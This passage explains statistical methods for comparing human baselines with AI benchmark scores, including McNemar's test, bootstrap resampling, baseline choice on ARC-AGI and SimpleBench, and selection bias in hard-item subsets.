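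Disputes over published baselines are often about this choice. The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, lists people at 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the benchmark's technical paper implies a human score of about 53%. A model that scored 70% would be well below the 100% baseline but well above the 53% one.

For ARC-AGI-3, in which players learn unfamiliar games, the original baseline was the second-best person's performance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with a baseline this demanding, one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. Epoch AI marks both the best and the average participant on its charts for a benchmark based on the game *Earthborne Rangers*, so readers can see how much the comparison depends on which baseline is used.

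### Uncertainty when both sides answer the same items

Because people and the held-out model answered the same 150 items, the evaluator can compare them item by item. Take one randomly chosen person's answer to each item, and suppose the results are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 56 | 37 |
| **Person wrong** | 16 | 41 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 53 items on which the person and the model differ. If neither were better, each of these items would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 37 to 16 would occur less than 1% of the time. The gap is 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 23 points.

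The two percentages alone are not enough to run the test. If people's successes were unrelated to the model's, scores of 62% and 48% would give a split of about 48 to 27, and the evidence for a difference would be weaker (a probability of about 2%). Evaluators should therefore publish all four counts.

McNemar's test uses one answer per item and doesn't account for the possibility that another group of people would have done better or worse. Entering all 750 human answers as separate items would be a mistake, because it would count each of the model's answers five times and make the result look far more certain than it is.

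Resampling can account for both sources of chance:

1. Draw 150 items at random from the 150, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 30 people at random from the 30, also allowing repeats.
3. Keep the drawn people's answers to the drawn items, and the model's answers to the same items. An answer counts twice if its item or its person came up twice.
4. Calculate the gap between people and the model.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

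Related items should stay together in step 1. Pan and colleagues resampled their 32 videos instead of individual steps, because steps from one video resemble each other. The gap between people and the best model was 16.9 points, with an interval of 13.8 to 20.0. They kept the same three raters in every resample, so this interval doesn't reflect how other people might have scored. The raters' overall scores ranged only from 69.6 to 71.7, but all three were experts, and members of the public might do worse.

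The number of people tested matters most when it is small. If skill varies between people with a standard deviation of 12 points, testing 30 people adds about 2 points to the standard error of the human average, while testing five adds more than 5 points. With one person, as in *FactoryBench*, researchers cannot estimate this variation.

SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning with many trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), each person answered 25 randomly chosen questions, while models answer the whole set. The nine people gave 225 answers for 213 questions, or about one per question on average.

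On 8 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the leaderboard with 86.6%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra Pro with 86.5%. Both are above the human average, Claude Fable 5.1 by 2.9 points, but the baseline is too imprecise to establish that they are better than typical people of this kind. The baseline's 95% margin would be about 5 points either way if the 225 answers were independent, and nearly 10 if the nine people also differed in skill with a standard deviation of 10 points. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page calls the baseline provisional.

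Neither McNemar's test nor resampling removes selection bias, because both use only the 150 selected items, all of which the screening model failed. The interval of 5 to 23 points therefore describes the gap only on items like these. Even a very small p-value from McNemar's test can't support "People significantly outperform models on this benchmark" unless people also answer a random sample of the other items.

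### The case for a single headline number

Many evaluators would still prefer to publish one human score and one model score. A report on a new model may cover dozens of benchmarks, and few readers will study a paragraph of conditions for each. A single figure also lets people follow progress. McCaslin and colleagues point out that human performance is a more stable reference point than the latest model's score, and a fixed line on a chart is easy to understand. Long lists of caveats can also obscure a clear result.

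It makes sense to keep the headline short, but a few extra words are enough to prevent the worst misreadings. For example, "People 62%, held-out model 48%, on 150 items another model failed" fits in a chart label. The details can go in a note, as long as the label identifies the items.

The argument from comparability is weaker, because 84% and 62% in the invented example are both percentages but come from different tests. Even a model's score on a single benchmark can depend heavily on the conditions. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an ARC Prize announcement that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with one test setup and 99% with another.

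Headlines about hard questions, such as "people beat models", also go out of date. When the top model had scored 81.9%, the SimpleBench team wrote that the human baseline outperformed every model tested. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored above that baseline. Naming the model and the date keeps a comparison true after a better model appears.

Reporting a human score without explanation is most defensible when people answered the full benchmark, or a large random sample of it, and were graded the same way as the models. Readers who skip the details will still get roughly the right idea. If people answered only a hard subset, those readers will probably assume that the score describes the whole benchmark, so the selection rule has to appear next to the score.
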